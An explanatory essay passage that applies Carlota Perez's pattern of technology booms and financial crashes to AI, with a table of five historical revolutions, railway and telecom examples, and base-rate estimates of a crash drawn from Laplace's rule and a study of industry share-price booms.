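In *Technological Revolutions and Financial Capital* (2002), the economist Carlota Perez described a recurring pattern. Investors first put a lot of money into a new technology and build far more than customers will pay for. A crash follows, and governments change the rules. The technology then spreads through the whole economy, and many more people benefit. Perez identified five such revolutions since 1771. The table lists Perez's approximate dates and what happened in each crash.

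| Technologies | Crash | What happened | Wider gains begin |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cotton machinery and canals | 1793 | The British government made emergency loans to merchants | 1797 |
| Steam engines and railways | 1847 | Ministers let the Bank of England break its legal limit on issuing notes | 1850 |
| Steel and electricity | 1893 | About 500 American banks closed, some temporarily | 1895 |
| Cars, oil and mass production | 1929 | About 9,000 American banks failed by 1933 | 1943 in the United States |
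| Computers and the internet | 2000 | Many technology firms failed, but banks held up | Disputed |

Four of the five crashes involved emergency rescues or widespread bank closures. But the technologies were only part of the cause. Britain went to war with France in 1793, for example, and harvests failed before 1847. In the fourth case, a depression and a world war came between the crash and the good years, which is a reason not to take comfort in later gains.

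When Duke CE, a business-education company, applies Perez's pattern to AI, it asks separately whether the economic benefits arrive roughly on schedule and whether financial damage stays within the technology sector. The answers give four futures. The best is a "productive shakeout", in which weak firms fail and the technology delivers its economic benefits. Another, in which a severe financial crisis is followed by large benefits, would be good in the long run but still disorderly.

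Railways show how much outcomes can vary even for one technology. British railway shares roughly doubled between 1843 and 1845, then lost about two-thirds of their value by 1850, but Britain still ended up with nearly three times as much track as in 1844. In the United States, the bank Jay Cooke & Company failed in September 1873 after lending heavily to the Northern Pacific Railway, and the New York Stock Exchange closed for ten days. Railway companies later cut wages, and about 100 people died in the strikes and riots of 1877. The telecoms bust after 2000 bankrupted large companies but caused no bank runs, and the companies' fibre-optic cables later carried cheap broadband.

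Perez's cases are a poor basis for a probability because Perez chose them knowing how they ended. A simple rule for estimating a probability from few cases is

*chance next time = (crashes + 1) / (cases + 2)*

By Laplace's rule of succession, five crashes in five cases imply an 86 percent chance (6/7) of a crash in the next case. If the list omitted five similar technologies that spread without a crash, the chance would be 50 percent (6/12). It is also unclear whether AI is a new case. In *What Is AI's Place in History?* (2024), Perez treated it as part of the computer revolution, which has already had its crash.

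A fairer method picks out booms by a fixed rule before looking at how they ended. *Bubbles for Fama* (2019), by Robin Greenwood, Andrei Shleifer and Yang You, uses this method. It found 40 occasions since 1926 when the share prices of an American industry had at least doubled in two years. In 21 of them, prices then crashed, falling by at least 40 percent within two years. A boom of this kind therefore has about an even chance of ending in a crash. Chip makers' shares fell by a quarter in October and November 2026, which isn't yet a crash by that definition. Most of the 21 crashes did little harm outside their own industries, so the even chance of a crash is a base rate for investors' losses and only a starting point for *d*.
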